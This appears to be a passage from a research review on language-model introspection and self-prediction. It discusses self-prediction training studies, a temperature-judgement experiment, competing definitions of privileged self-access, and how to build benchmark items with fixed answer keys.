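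Some positive results depend on leaving the self-description in the conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questionnaires about their intentions in a specific task, followed by the task. They varied settings such as the temperature and the instructions, and checked whether stated intentions and behaviour changed together. For sycophancy, the correlation was +0.47 when the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation and −0.07 when they were in separate ones. The models' stated intentions were fairly stable between the two set-ups, but their behaviour wasn't, so seeing the questionnaire in the context must have changed what they did.

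For an honesty task about expressing confidence, however, the correlation fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. It therefore persists in separate contexts, although a few models account for much of it. Blandfort and Pawar also studied a different question, since this result concerns how one model varies with its settings and instructions and includes no comparison with what other models would have predicted.

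The distinction between one answer and a rate makes it harder to explain an experiment in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers. One was Macbeth, who was looking for a condo and cared about features such as ceiling height. The researchers set the importance of each feature at random and never stated it in the training data. They then asked the model, in separate contexts, how heavily it was weighing each feature. Its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights the researchers inferred from its choices. Without this training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result.

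These weights govern many choices, so the model was reporting more than a feature of one reply. But each prompt presented a specific choice, and the weights may have been active while the model considered it, as a rate across a hundred situations would not be. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the model was introspecting, because learning the preferences may also have taught it to describe them.

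After further training on accurate reports, GPT-4o also became better at reporting preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. It is harder to rule out common sense as an explanation for these reports, since another model could also guess which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Asking a second model to estimate the same preference weights would show how much of the 0.71 correlation requires knowledge of GPT-4o.

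## Training a model to predict itself

Plunkett and colleagues found with their imaginary shoppers that fine-tuning can teach a model to report on itself. But the same training can change the behaviour the model reports.

### A target that moves

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60 of 100 questions of some kind, and a researcher wants it to know this.

1. The researcher measures the behaviour and gets 60%.
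2. The researcher trains the model to reply "60" when asked how often it would say yes.
3. The researcher measures the behaviour again. The trained model says yes 70% of the time.

The model has learned exactly what it was taught, but its prediction describes how it behaved before training. The result would be stable if the model's predictions matched its behaviour when the researcher measured that behaviour again.

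The researcher could try again with 70 as the label. If each round starts from the original model, and training moves the rate to 70% whatever the label, the second round succeeds. But the rate may depend on the label. If each extra point in the label raises the rate by 0.4 points, the measured rates run 70%, 74%, 75.6% and so on, settling near 76.7%. If each extra point raises it by more than one point, the gap between label and rate grows. And if each round continues from the last model and raises the rate another ten points, the prediction stays ten points behind until the rate can't rise any further.

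Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition for repeated retraining to settle on a single stable model, which is that the data must not shift too much when the model changes. The standard proof also needs a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) training loss, which neural networks don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) drops that requirement but assumes that the data depend smoothly on the model's predictions. This assumption may fail for self-prediction, because two language models could both predict 70% and behave differently.

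An experiment on a related problem suggests that it matters which model each round of training starts from. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on text written by the one before. When every round restarted from the initial model, the trait mostly held steady or faded, and in one such setting it clearly grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When models were trained on preferences between answers and each round continued from the previous model, the trait often kept growing. This is only an analogy, because these models learned from their own outputs and not from statements about themselves. A trait that fades, like one that grows, would also make older labels wrong.

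### One round with four models

Blandfort and Pawar ran a single round of self-prediction training on four models, using a bias towards the word "yes" as the behaviour to predict. They measured the bias with a set of yes/no questions from Anthropic. "Yes" expresses a given attitude in some of the questions, and "no" expresses it in others. If a model expresses the attitude 80% of the time when the word for it is "yes" and 55% of the time when it is "no", the gap between the two rates is 25 percentage points. They chose this bias because the gap differs between models, while overall rates of agreement are similar.

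During training, each model saw several example questions of one kind and learned to state how many of 100 such questions it would answer "yes". Blandfort and Pawar then compared predicted and measured gaps on 40 categories of question left out of training. The table shows the correlations. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect predictor would only reach a correlation of about 0.98.

| Model | Untrained, with its own behaviour | Trained, with its new behaviour | Trained, with its old behaviour | Shift in the gap |
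|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.117 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.042 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. Gemma's behaviour barely changed, and its predictions fit its old and new behaviour equally well, so one round of training nearly produced a stable result. Training changed the behaviour Qwen was learning to predict, so its predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

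Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it "used to be", but Llama's row shows a much better fit with its new behaviour. They also measured the new behaviour on a smaller sample, which should have lowered the correlation. The simplest explanation is that the row's two numbers are swapped. If so, the old behaviour fits better by 0.20 for Llama and 0.10 for Qwen, the two models that shifted most, and there is almost no difference for the other two. If the row is correct, Llama's predictions came true partly because training moved its behaviour towards them.

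Correlation also doesn't change when every value shifts by the same amount. If all of Llama's gaps had grown by 27 points, its predictions would correlate equally well with the old and new gaps, even though they would be 27 points too low for the new ones.

### What the training didn't teach

Blandfort and Pawar also compared the models before and after this training on up to four of the main study's nine evaluations: demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving in to pushback and using a forbidden tool. Overall, the training did little to improve the models' predictions on these evaluations. When the models worked from a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour rose by 0.04 or less. When they saw the exact questions, it rose for Gemma, mostly because of one evaluation, and fell for the other three models.

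The most consistent improvement was on demographic bias, where the correlation for predictions from a description rose by between 0.04 and 0.41. For three of the four models, part of this gain did not reflect self-knowledge. Training had made their behaviour more typical, so the average behaviour of other models also predicted it better. Subtracting the change in how well that average predicts leaves a gain of between 0.07 and 0.29.

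Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 questions about properties of single answers. The Qwen model here is Qwen3 30B. Always guessing the most common property would score between 38% and 43%.

| Model | Single answers | Rates, from a description | Rates, from exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
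| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Training on one kind of prediction mainly improved that kind. So a developer can't train a model on questions about its next word, which take little compute, and expect it to predict how often it gives in to users.

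### Nine questions about a model's own behaviour

Zeng and colleagues trained models on a wider mix of questions. They call the ability "self-modeling" and test it with nine tasks, using problems in mathematics, programming, safety and social bias.

| Question to the model | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Will this edit to the prompt change your answer? | most common answer |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | average value |
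| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | most common answer |
| Which of three parts of the prompt, if removed, would affect your output most? | most common answer |
| How likely are you to answer this correctly? | average value |
| What confidence did you report when you answered this? | average value |
| How likely is a given feature to appear in your output? | average value |
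| What will your full output be? | zero |
| What edit would change your answer? | zero |

Skill is again the margin over a baseline that gives the same reply to every item. The researchers choose that reply after measuring the model's behaviour, which makes the baseline harder to beat. Even matching it requires a rough estimate of how often the model's answers change.

The arithmetic problem from the first section is an example of the first task. It implies that a man called Alex weighs 498 pounds, and an edit adds a note that his recorded weight is 497. The edit changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. In the sample responses, both models pointed out the conflict and followed the note. When asked for a prediction, both answered that they would ignore the note and rely on the stated relationship.

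Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction, and it changed its answer in only three of ten runs, so its prediction counts as correct. All three models described the sensible way to solve the problem, but only Claude Opus 4.7 usually solved it that way.

### Training by reinforcement

Zeng and colleagues built their training data from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four they use for testing. A helper model proposes an edit to a prompt, meant either to change the answer of the model being trained or to keep it the same. The software runs the model being trained on both versions of the prompt and records its answers. If the edit doesn't have the intended effect, the helper receives the result and proposes another edit. Each model needs its own data, because an edit that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

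The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 replies to each question, the software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. A reply earns 0.5 points for following the required format and up to 1 more point for accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of all the tasks, and each model's average skill rose. The seven-task column below, calculated from their scores for each task, leaves out the two tasks with a baseline of zero. The last column gives their estimate of how much of the gain in raw score came from more accurate predictions, rather than from more replies in a readable format.

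| Model | Skill, nine tasks | Skill, seven tasks | Gain due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 → 0.092 | −0.104 → 0.000 | 45% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.080 → 0.127 | −0.027 → −0.001 | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.108 → 0.120 | −0.013 → −0.002 | 88% |

On average across the seven tasks with a real baseline, training raised all three models only to the level of the dummy. On individual tasks, all three scored 0.07 to 0.11 above the dummy at choosing which of three edits would change their answer, and GPT-OSS and Qwen scored 0.10 and 0.04 above it at picking the most influential part of the prompt. All three scored below it when predicting whether an edit would change their answer, how likely it was to do so, and what confidence they had reported.

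The positive averages therefore come from the two free-text tasks, and neither requires much self-knowledge. A model can predict its full output by answering the prompt again. It can change its answer to an arithmetic problem by changing one of the numbers in the problem, which would also change any competent model's answer. The untrained models' scores include the same two tasks, so DeepSeek-V3.1's leading average of 0.147 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears.

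Zeng and colleagues also trained each model on one task at a time and tested it on all nine. Averaged over the nine single-task runs, skill rose from −0.007 to 0.040 for Llama and from 0.080 to 0.118 for GPT-OSS, but stayed at about 0.107 for Qwen. Llama and GPT-OSS are also the models whose gains came mostly from readable replies. Before training, GPT-OSS often used up its token limit on reasoning and never gave an answer. A model that learns to answer within the limit on one task will probably do so on the others, which may explain some of the transfer between tasks.

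A harder kind of training data used whole conversations. The helper changed something early in a conversation, the software replayed the rest, and a judge model rated the resulting behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained model had to predict the rating. Training on this data raised the average skill of Llama and GPT-OSS on the nine tasks but lowered Qwen's.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example replies, transferred worse than reinforcement learning. When Llama was trained this way to predict how likely an edit was to change its answer, its average skill fell to −0.069, and it produced gibberish on some of the other tasks. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised its average skill to 0.070.

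### Whether an outsider does as well

Zeng and colleagues had models trained on the edit-likelihood task predict each other's behaviour. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. The skill scores were 0.129 for Qwen and 0.067 for GPT-OSS when predicting Qwen, and 0.125 for GPT-OSS and 0.085 for Qwen when predicting GPT-OSS.

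Llama was the weakest of the three models before training, so it may have lost because of low general ability. A difference in ability can't explain why Qwen and GPT-OSS each won at predicting their own behaviour, but each model's resemblance to itself could. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the gains don't consistently amount to introspection, and that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on which model it is predicting.

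Karvonen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with a similar task. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about their own responses to edits, and separately on the same kind of data about the other model. Each model learned to predict the other's responses as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8 also did about as well as the models trained on their own behaviour, although it had no such training and saw only the transcript and the question. A good reader of the conversation must therefore be able to work out most of what the training taught.

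### How fast the target moves

Zeng and colleagues checked whether labels measured before training went out of date. They ran versions of the edit-likelihood training in which they periodically remeasured some of the labels on the partly trained Llama. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that changed its answer than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

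| Training | Original labels | Labels measured again |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, replies include both outputs | 0.731 | 0.718 to 0.725 |
| Supervised, replies give only the probability | 0.667 | 0.633 to 0.693 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.700 | 0.506 to 0.665 |

Their statement that new labels made no significant difference is based on the supervised runs. With reinforcement learning, every run with new labels did worse, and the runs that replaced more labels at a time did worst. The answer key for this score appears to come from the model before training, so a run would lose points for correctly predicting the model's new behaviour. But the version with new labels also did worse on the nine-task benchmark, where the key comes from the trained model itself. It scored 0.039, against 0.070 for the version with old labels. Noise in the new labels may have done more harm than the old labels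 being outdated.

These runs measure changes in the model's own behaviour, the target of its predictions, only through their effect on a score, but other results in the same paper show that behaviour did change. After training on all the tasks, accuracy on a general exam fell from 74.3% to 69.7% for Qwen and from 73.6% to 68.5% for GPT-OSS, and rose from 44.3% to 46.9% for Llama. In a separate safety test, GPT-OSS behaved worse after self-prediction training than before.

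Zeng and colleagues expected little movement because they trained only a small set of added weights. But this technique doesn't guarantee a stable target, since Blandfort and Pawar also used it and the gap in one of their models moved by 27 points. The behaviours also differ, and a habit of saying "yes" may be easier to disturb than the answer to an arithmetic problem, particularly when the training consists of questions about saying "yes".

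The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider how accurate the models' predictions were. Suppose training changes the correct answer to 5% of yes/no items. The accuracy of a model that had learned every old label would fall from 100% to 95%. If the model had learned only 70% of them, its accuracy would fall from 70% to about 68%, a smaller drop partly because some of its errors would become correct by luck. Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their gaps well enough for a shift to show, but Zeng and colleagues' models made so many other errors that a shift of this size would be hard to detect.

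A trainer can also slow changes in the behaviour the model is learning to predict by penalising the model for departing from its original outputs. Zeng and colleagues used no such penalty, while Karvonen and colleagues examine one in an appendix. The penalty must still let the model change its answers to questions about itself, because the training is meant to improve them.

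## The temperature test and the meaning of access

Researchers can agree on how well a model predicted itself and still disagree about whether it introspected, because they define introspection differently. An experiment in which a model judges its own temperature, or randomness setting, shows how the definitions differ.

### A sentence about elephants

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants. In the same reply, the model had to reflect on whether, given that sentence, its temperature was high or low, and end with "HIGH" or "LOW". At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and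 answered "HIGH".

Both answers were right, although the model can't look up its temperature. The software applies the setting after the network has computed its scores, so it affects the model only through the words the software draws. When Comșa and Shanahan asked only for an estimate of its temperature, Gemini usually answered that it had none, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. It did better when it had a sentence of its own to examine.

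They consider the temperature case a minimal example of introspection. The setting affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from the style to its answer. They don't consider it introspection when Gemini 1.5 wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, so it was probably imitating how human writers talk about their work. In the temperature case, the model had no human reports to imitate, because people have no sampling temperature.

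Comșa and Shanahan wanted to clarify a concept, so they gave examples and did not measure how often the model was right.

### Other models judge the same sentences

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which three researchers from the 21-model study wrote with Harvey Lederman, turned the example into an experiment. It prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). Each model answered these nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

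The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. They seem to have based their answers on how creative the sentence was, which depends on both the request and the temperature.

A second experiment used only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. It compared three judges:

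- the writer, judging its sentence in the same reply
- the same model in a fresh run, which saw the sentence and the kind of sentence requested
- a different model with the same information

No judge beat random guessing, which would be right about half the time, and the writers were no more accurate than the other models. A model that answers "HIGH" after every crazy sentence and "LOW" after every factual one would score exactly 50% on those prompts, because half of the temperatures in this experiment were high.

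This result also weakens Comșa and Shanahan's example, since their definition requires an accurate report. It counts against a private source of information, which would have raised the writer's accuracy above chance. But because all the judges performed at chance, the comparison can't show whether a writer would have an advantage when the text does reveal the temperature.

Temperature is unlikely to provide such a source, because the setting acts outside the network. At most, a model could detect that the software had drawn words to which the model had given a low probability, but these models showed no sign of doing so. This ability would give the model that wrote the text an advantage over a different model, though a copy of the same model could make the same comparison.

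### Three standards

Comșa and Shanahan call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They leave out the traditional idea that a mind is directly present to itself. Their definition follows the view of some philosophers that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

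Song, Lederman and colleagues object with an example. Someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The patient then correctly reports a fever. The fever caused this report, through the thermometer, but few people would call it introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan could answer that the model produces its own evidence within a single reply. They insisted on a single reply because any model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been the speaker from the start. But that fact also supports the objection, because if another model can continue after the elephant sentence and judge it equally well, the judgement doesn't depend on having written it.

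Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could run with the same amount of computing or less. The process may still make mistakes. Their reason is practical, since a self-report is of little use if an outsider can learn as much with the same amount of computing. The temperature test fails this standard because anyone can ask the model for a sentence and judge it. A model would pass if it could read off an internal setting that an outsider could find only with a probe that takes a lot of computing.

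In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that introspection requires privileged access but don't think this is enough. A model that labels a film review as positive gets the label from its internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. They also require a second-order process, one that represents another of the model's states as a state. Taking another state as input isn't enough, because every layer of the network does that.

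They illustrate the difference with an example in which someone alters a model's activations, the numbers inside its network. If the alteration makes the activations unusually large, and large activations make the model more likely to write "my activations were altered", the report would be reliable and the altered state would cause it. But large activations might simply trigger the sentence, without anything in the model representing that they had been altered.

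A researcher could test for more by producing large activations without tampering, and tampered activations of ordinary size. Evidence that the model used the signal for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence, would also help. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for a second-order process, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Their standard is therefore the hardest of the three to apply.

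### Classifiers that see only the input

A researcher can check whether a task requires access to internal states before looking for a second-order process. Singh and colleagues did this for an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had grouped sentences by the activations they produced in a model. The model saw examples with their group labels and then had to label a new sentence. Its success seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations.

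However, a label computed from activations may also be predictable from the text. In one version, the measurement tracked whether a sentence described morally acceptable behaviour, which a model can judge from the sentence alone. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input, using the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its layers process them in context. These classifiers predicted the labels as accurately as the models did. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer predicted them, the models' accuracy fell to near chance.

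Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs. In one prompt, the model is told that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and is then asked who manufactured it. The real answer is Nissan. The model had to predict labels that depended on how strongly each of the two answers showed up in its activations. Linear classifiers given only the vectors for the names did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up simple properties such as how common a name is.

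These controls show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but not that they lacked it or that every test of this type must fail.

The formal privileged-access condition in *Can LLMs Introspect?* also has a problem. It requires the input to carry little information about the label while the hidden states carry a lot. But unless someone tampers with the model, its input determines its hidden states, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can work out from the input whatever the hidden states contain. The condition therefore makes sense only for an observer with limited resources. Song, Lederman and colleagues set one such limit, on computation. A linear classifier is a very limited observer, so its success is strong evidence that a task is easy for outsiders, but its failure would prove little.

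In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) had four open models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to maximise a score without being told what it measured. The score was computed from the models' activations, for instance from how positive the activations made the sentence appear. Because the words never changed, they carried no information about a model's internal state, and the model could raise the score only by changing that state.

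In the main sentiment test, the activations became more positive over the turns, but this also happened when the researchers rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Across all the tests, some effects of the feedback were statistically significant but small and inconsistent. The experiment tested control of internal states, so it doesn't rule out that models can report states they can't control.

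The input-only check would also work for self-prediction. A researcher could train a small classifier on prompts and a model's measured behaviour, then test whether it predicts that behaviour on new prompts as well as the model itself does. The classifier would be a weaker version of the trained outsider in Binder and colleagues' study, but it would need less compute.

### Whether self-simulation counts

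The three standards lead to different conclusions about self-simulation, which is Binder and colleagues' suggestion that a model works out "Togo" internally and then picks out the "o".

| How the model arrives at its report | Causal link | Advantage over outsiders | Second-order process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges its own finished text | yes, if accurate | no | no |
| Simulates a short answer internally | yes, if accurate | depends on the outsider | no |
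| Represents its own state as a state | yes, if accurate | only if outsiders can't do as well at the same cost | yes |

Self-simulation meets Comșa and Shanahan's standard if the answer the model has worked out but not written counts as an internal state. They mention simulating future actions internally as one way people may come to know their own minds.

Whether a self-prediction counts as privileged under Song, Lederman and colleagues' standard depends on what the outsider may do. An outsider who can run the model can give it the original list of countries and read "Togo". This takes about as much computing as the prediction, so the model has no advantage. But their paper cites Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged self-access, and there the outsider was a different model that had only examples of the first model's behaviour. Aoki and colleagues also limit the outsider,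 whom they define as someone who knows only the model's input and output texts.

If outsiders may run the model, a prediction meets the standard more easily when checking it would take a lot of computation. Finding out how often a model gives in to pushback on a hundred algebra questions takes a hundred conversations, while asking the model for the rate takes one, so a reliable answer would easily count as privileged access. But Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted such rates no better for themselves than for AI agents in general.

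Singh and colleagues don't count self-simulation as introspection because they don't consider it second-order. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) instead proposes the criterion that making a decision and reporting it share computational structure. Self-simulation would fit that criterion well, since the model reuses the process that produces its answers. *Me, Myself, and π* defines introspection as reasoning inside the network about the model's own policy, and excludes simulation that the model writes out as text.

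Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to the concepts each model has learned. Suppose a model has to predict whether its choice between two actions would be "wealth-seeking". If its concept of wealth-seeking influences both the choice and the prediction, the two will tend to agree, even if the model doesn't monitor how it makes choices. Another model with a somewhat different concept will make more mistakes when predicting the first model's choice. This would also explain the effect of similarity between models in the 21-model study.

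Lindsey prefers to call a model's ability to predict its own answers self-modeling, self-knowledge or self-simulation, and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. If a model would answer "Togo" to a prompt, that is true of it even while it is doing something else, whereas it is in an internal state at a particular time. The distinction suits self-prediction tests because their answer keys record what a model does, not its internal states.

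A correct prediction doesn't show which process produced it. A model that predicts "o" might have memorised that it tends to say "Togo", worked out "Togo" and picked out the letter (simulation), or represented its inclination to say "Togo" and reported that (monitoring). Changing the model's behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did, can count against memorisation, but it can't separate simulation from monitoring, since both would follow the new behaviour. Replacing "Togo" with "Peru" inside the network wouldn't separate them either, because the prediction should change to "e" in both cases.

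Finding separate circuits for predicting and answering would be better evidence. If disabling part of the network ruined the model's predictions but not its answers, the predictions would depend on something beyond the process that produces the answers. The disabled part might only be used to pick out letters, so the researcher would also have to check that the model could still name the second letter of an ordinary word.

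Experiments that insert a concept into a model's activations provide a different kind of evidence, because the researcher sets the internal state that the model has to report. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters, added it to Claude's activations during an unrelated prompt, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could give the concept away. An outsider reading the prompt couldn't have known the answer. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on open models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a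 real injection. In one version of the test that also offered prompt manipulation as an explanation, Llama 3.1 70B chose it for 37.6% of real injections and chose the correct explanation for 40.2%. These models may have noticed that something was unusual without identifying it as a change to their internal state. Lindsey's result for Claude could have the same explanation, though Singh and colleagues couldn't test that model's activations.

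## How to build an item that has a right answer

Researchers need items with a right answer, whichever definition of introspection they adopt. Even on a sound item, a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar list eight places where a self-prediction test can go wrong, from the wording of the question to the scoring of the behaviour, and the model's access to information about itself is only one of them.

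### How the designs differ

Only in the top two rows of this table does the right answer depend on the answer the model gives.

| Design | What decides the right answer | Where the researcher measures it | Rival explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will you answer no to this question?" | the answer itself | in the answer | none |
| Forecast of an act in the same conversation | behaviour that the forecast can change | after the forecast | none |
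| Bae's circular statements | logic | no behaviour to measure | hard logic, unusual wording |
| Ackerman's Second Chance Game | the model's earlier answer | earlier run | a changed prompt, guessing, added noise |
| Binder and colleagues' hypothetical questions | a property of the model's output | separate context | patterns another model could learn, a memorised self-description |
| Song and colleagues' sentence pairs | probabilities the model assigns to text | read off directly | similarity between models |
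| Dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π* | the model's choice after reasoning | ten separate runs | repeating the unreasoned choice |
| Refusals in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* | the model's verdict on its own reply | separate sessions | none |
| Blandfort and Pawar's conduct tests | rates across many prompts | separate contexts | general knowledge of AI systems, noisy measurement |
| Zeng and colleagues' edits | whether an edit changes the answer | several separate runs | always giving the most common reply |
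| Comșa and Shanahan's temperature question | a software setting | set by the researcher | none |

Measuring the behaviour in a separate run gives an item a right answer. The controls in the last column are needed to find out why a model answered correctly, and no single design includes them all.

### From a question to an answer key

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model can predict how it would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". Togo, Mali, Cuba and Iran are all reasonable, so models may well differ. The researcher asks the model whether the next country would be in Africa.

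The researcher first writes out the answer map, which lists the correct answer for each prediction the model could make. For example, a draft item might read "Say whether the country you are about to name is in Africa, then name it." This item is self-confirming, because a model that says "yes" can then name Togo and one that says "no" can name Cuba. Moving the choice of country to a separate context makes the map constant, so the correct answer is the same whatever the model predicts.

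The researcher should rewrite or reject any item that doesn't have exactly one fixed point. Bae had a program solve every circular problem and then worked out the solutions again from the finished prompts. The second check catches items whose wording doesn't match the intended rule.

The run that measures the behaviour must contain only the exact prompt quoted in the prediction question, along with any standing instructions. Otherwise the researcher may compare a correct prediction about one prompt with the model's reply to a different one. Small changes of setting can alter answers. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, when models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to change it.

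Asking for a property of the output, such as the continent, prevents a model from passing just by answering the quoted prompt. It also makes misunderstandings easier to spot. In an example from *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, a user called Annie asks what the model would say to "Hi, my name is Eliza". A model that misreads the question might ask Annie whether she wants to change her name. If Annie had asked a yes/no question about the reply, that response would clearly not be a prediction.

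The item should ask about a property that the researcher can determine from the model's output. "Would your answer be correct?" is a poor choice because the model needs to know the truth as well as its own answer, as Blandfort and Pawar note about their exam test. A program can check some properties, such as which continent a country is in. If a language model has to judge the output, it shouldn't be the model being tested. Ackerman used three judge models from other developers for short answers that didn't match the reference text, and dropped the cases on which they disagreed.

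The researcher also needs many prompts, and the model should name an African country on about half of them, so that a constant guess scores only about 50%. A set that is balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another, and balancing may not fully succeed. After Zeng and colleagues balanced one kind of training data for Llama 3.1 8B, the split between the two answers was still 42.5 to 57.5. When comparing several models, it is simpler to use the same prompts for all of them and subtract from each model's score the accuracy of always guessing that model's most common answer.

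The order of the options matters too, because a model may favour whichever comes first. When a question compared two options, Blandfort and Pawar swapped their order in half of the runs.

A prompt is a poor test of self-knowledge if all models reply to it alike. *Me, Myself, and π* reports how similar the text of eleven models' responses was. On the dilemmas, the two closest responses had an average similarity of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, but this doesn't show whether the models chose different actions. A better check is to compare the models on the property that the item asks about. The researcher should then make the answer key from new runs, because some of the differences in the runs used to choose the prompts will be due to chance.

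The model should also have about as much room to reason when it predicts as when it acts. If it has too little room when predicting, it may fail for lack of computation, and if it has too much, it can write out its answer and read the property from that. The country item avoids both problems by requiring a one-word reply in each run. For behaviour that needs long reasoning, the answer the model gives without reasoning can serve as a baseline.

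### Controls for outside knowledge

A model may predict its own answer correctly by using something that any observer could work out. We can test for this with cross-prediction, in which a closely similar model predicts the first model's answer, or with the input-only classifier from *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which takes fewer resources.

In the generic-subject control for the list prompt, the researcher would ask a model whether a capable AI system would name an African country. The model may still draw on its own tendencies when it answers. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models predicted another model's exam accuracy, their predictions fit their own results better (+0.28) than those of the model they were asked about (+0.21). Apparently, reading the questions was enough for the predicting model's own strengths and weaknesses to influence its predictions. The researcher should therefore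 check which model's behaviour the generic predictions fit best.

After any training, the researcher needs to measure the behaviour again, recalculate the baseline and repeat the outside predictions, because training can change the behaviour and make it easier to predict. To check whether greater predictability could explain their results, Binder and colleagues resampled the prompts so that the trained and untrained models' behaviour was about equally varied, and the results held.

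### A self-referring item that logic can solve

Suppose a model has to choose A, B or C, and the goal is to choose a letter that is correct if the model chooses it. The rules are:

- If you choose A, the correct answer is A.
- If you choose B, the correct answer is C.
- If you choose C, the correct answer is A.

A is the only answer that is correct if the model chooses it, so A is the right answer for every model. A model can find it by trying each of the three letters, so the item tests only logic.

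### An item that also needs self-knowledge

The researcher can make the rules depend on something the model does elsewhere. None of the studies in the table used this kind of item, so what follows is a proposal.

Let b be "yes" if the model names an African country in most separate runs of the list prompt, and "no" otherwise. The question quotes the list prompt, explains how the researcher determines b, and gives both sets of rules:

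| If you choose | Correct answer if b is "yes" | Correct answer if b is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | C | B |
| C | A | A |

A is the only answer that makes itself correct if b is "yes", and B is the only one if b is "no". The model can use logic to narrow the choice to these two letters, but it has to predict its own behaviour to choose between them. Its choice of letter can't change b, because the runs that determine b don't contain the puzzle.

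These rules leave a shortcut. In each column, the right answer is also the letter that appears most often, so a model could find it by counting. A stricter version uses every letter once per column:

| If you choose | Correct answer if b is "yes" | Correct answer if b is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | C |
| B | C | B |
| C | B | A |

The right answers are still A and B. The change also defeats a model that starts from a guess and keeps switching to the letter that would then be correct. This method reaches a right answer in at most two steps under the original rules, but under the stricter ones a model that starts from a wrong letter switches between the two wrong letters forever. The researcher should also shuffle the letters from item to item, since otherwise C is never right and a model that tends to choose A gets an unearned advantage.

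### Telling the two kinds of error apart

In another separate context, the researcher asks the plain question of whether the model would usually name an African country. If b is "yes", the pair of answers has these likely explanations:

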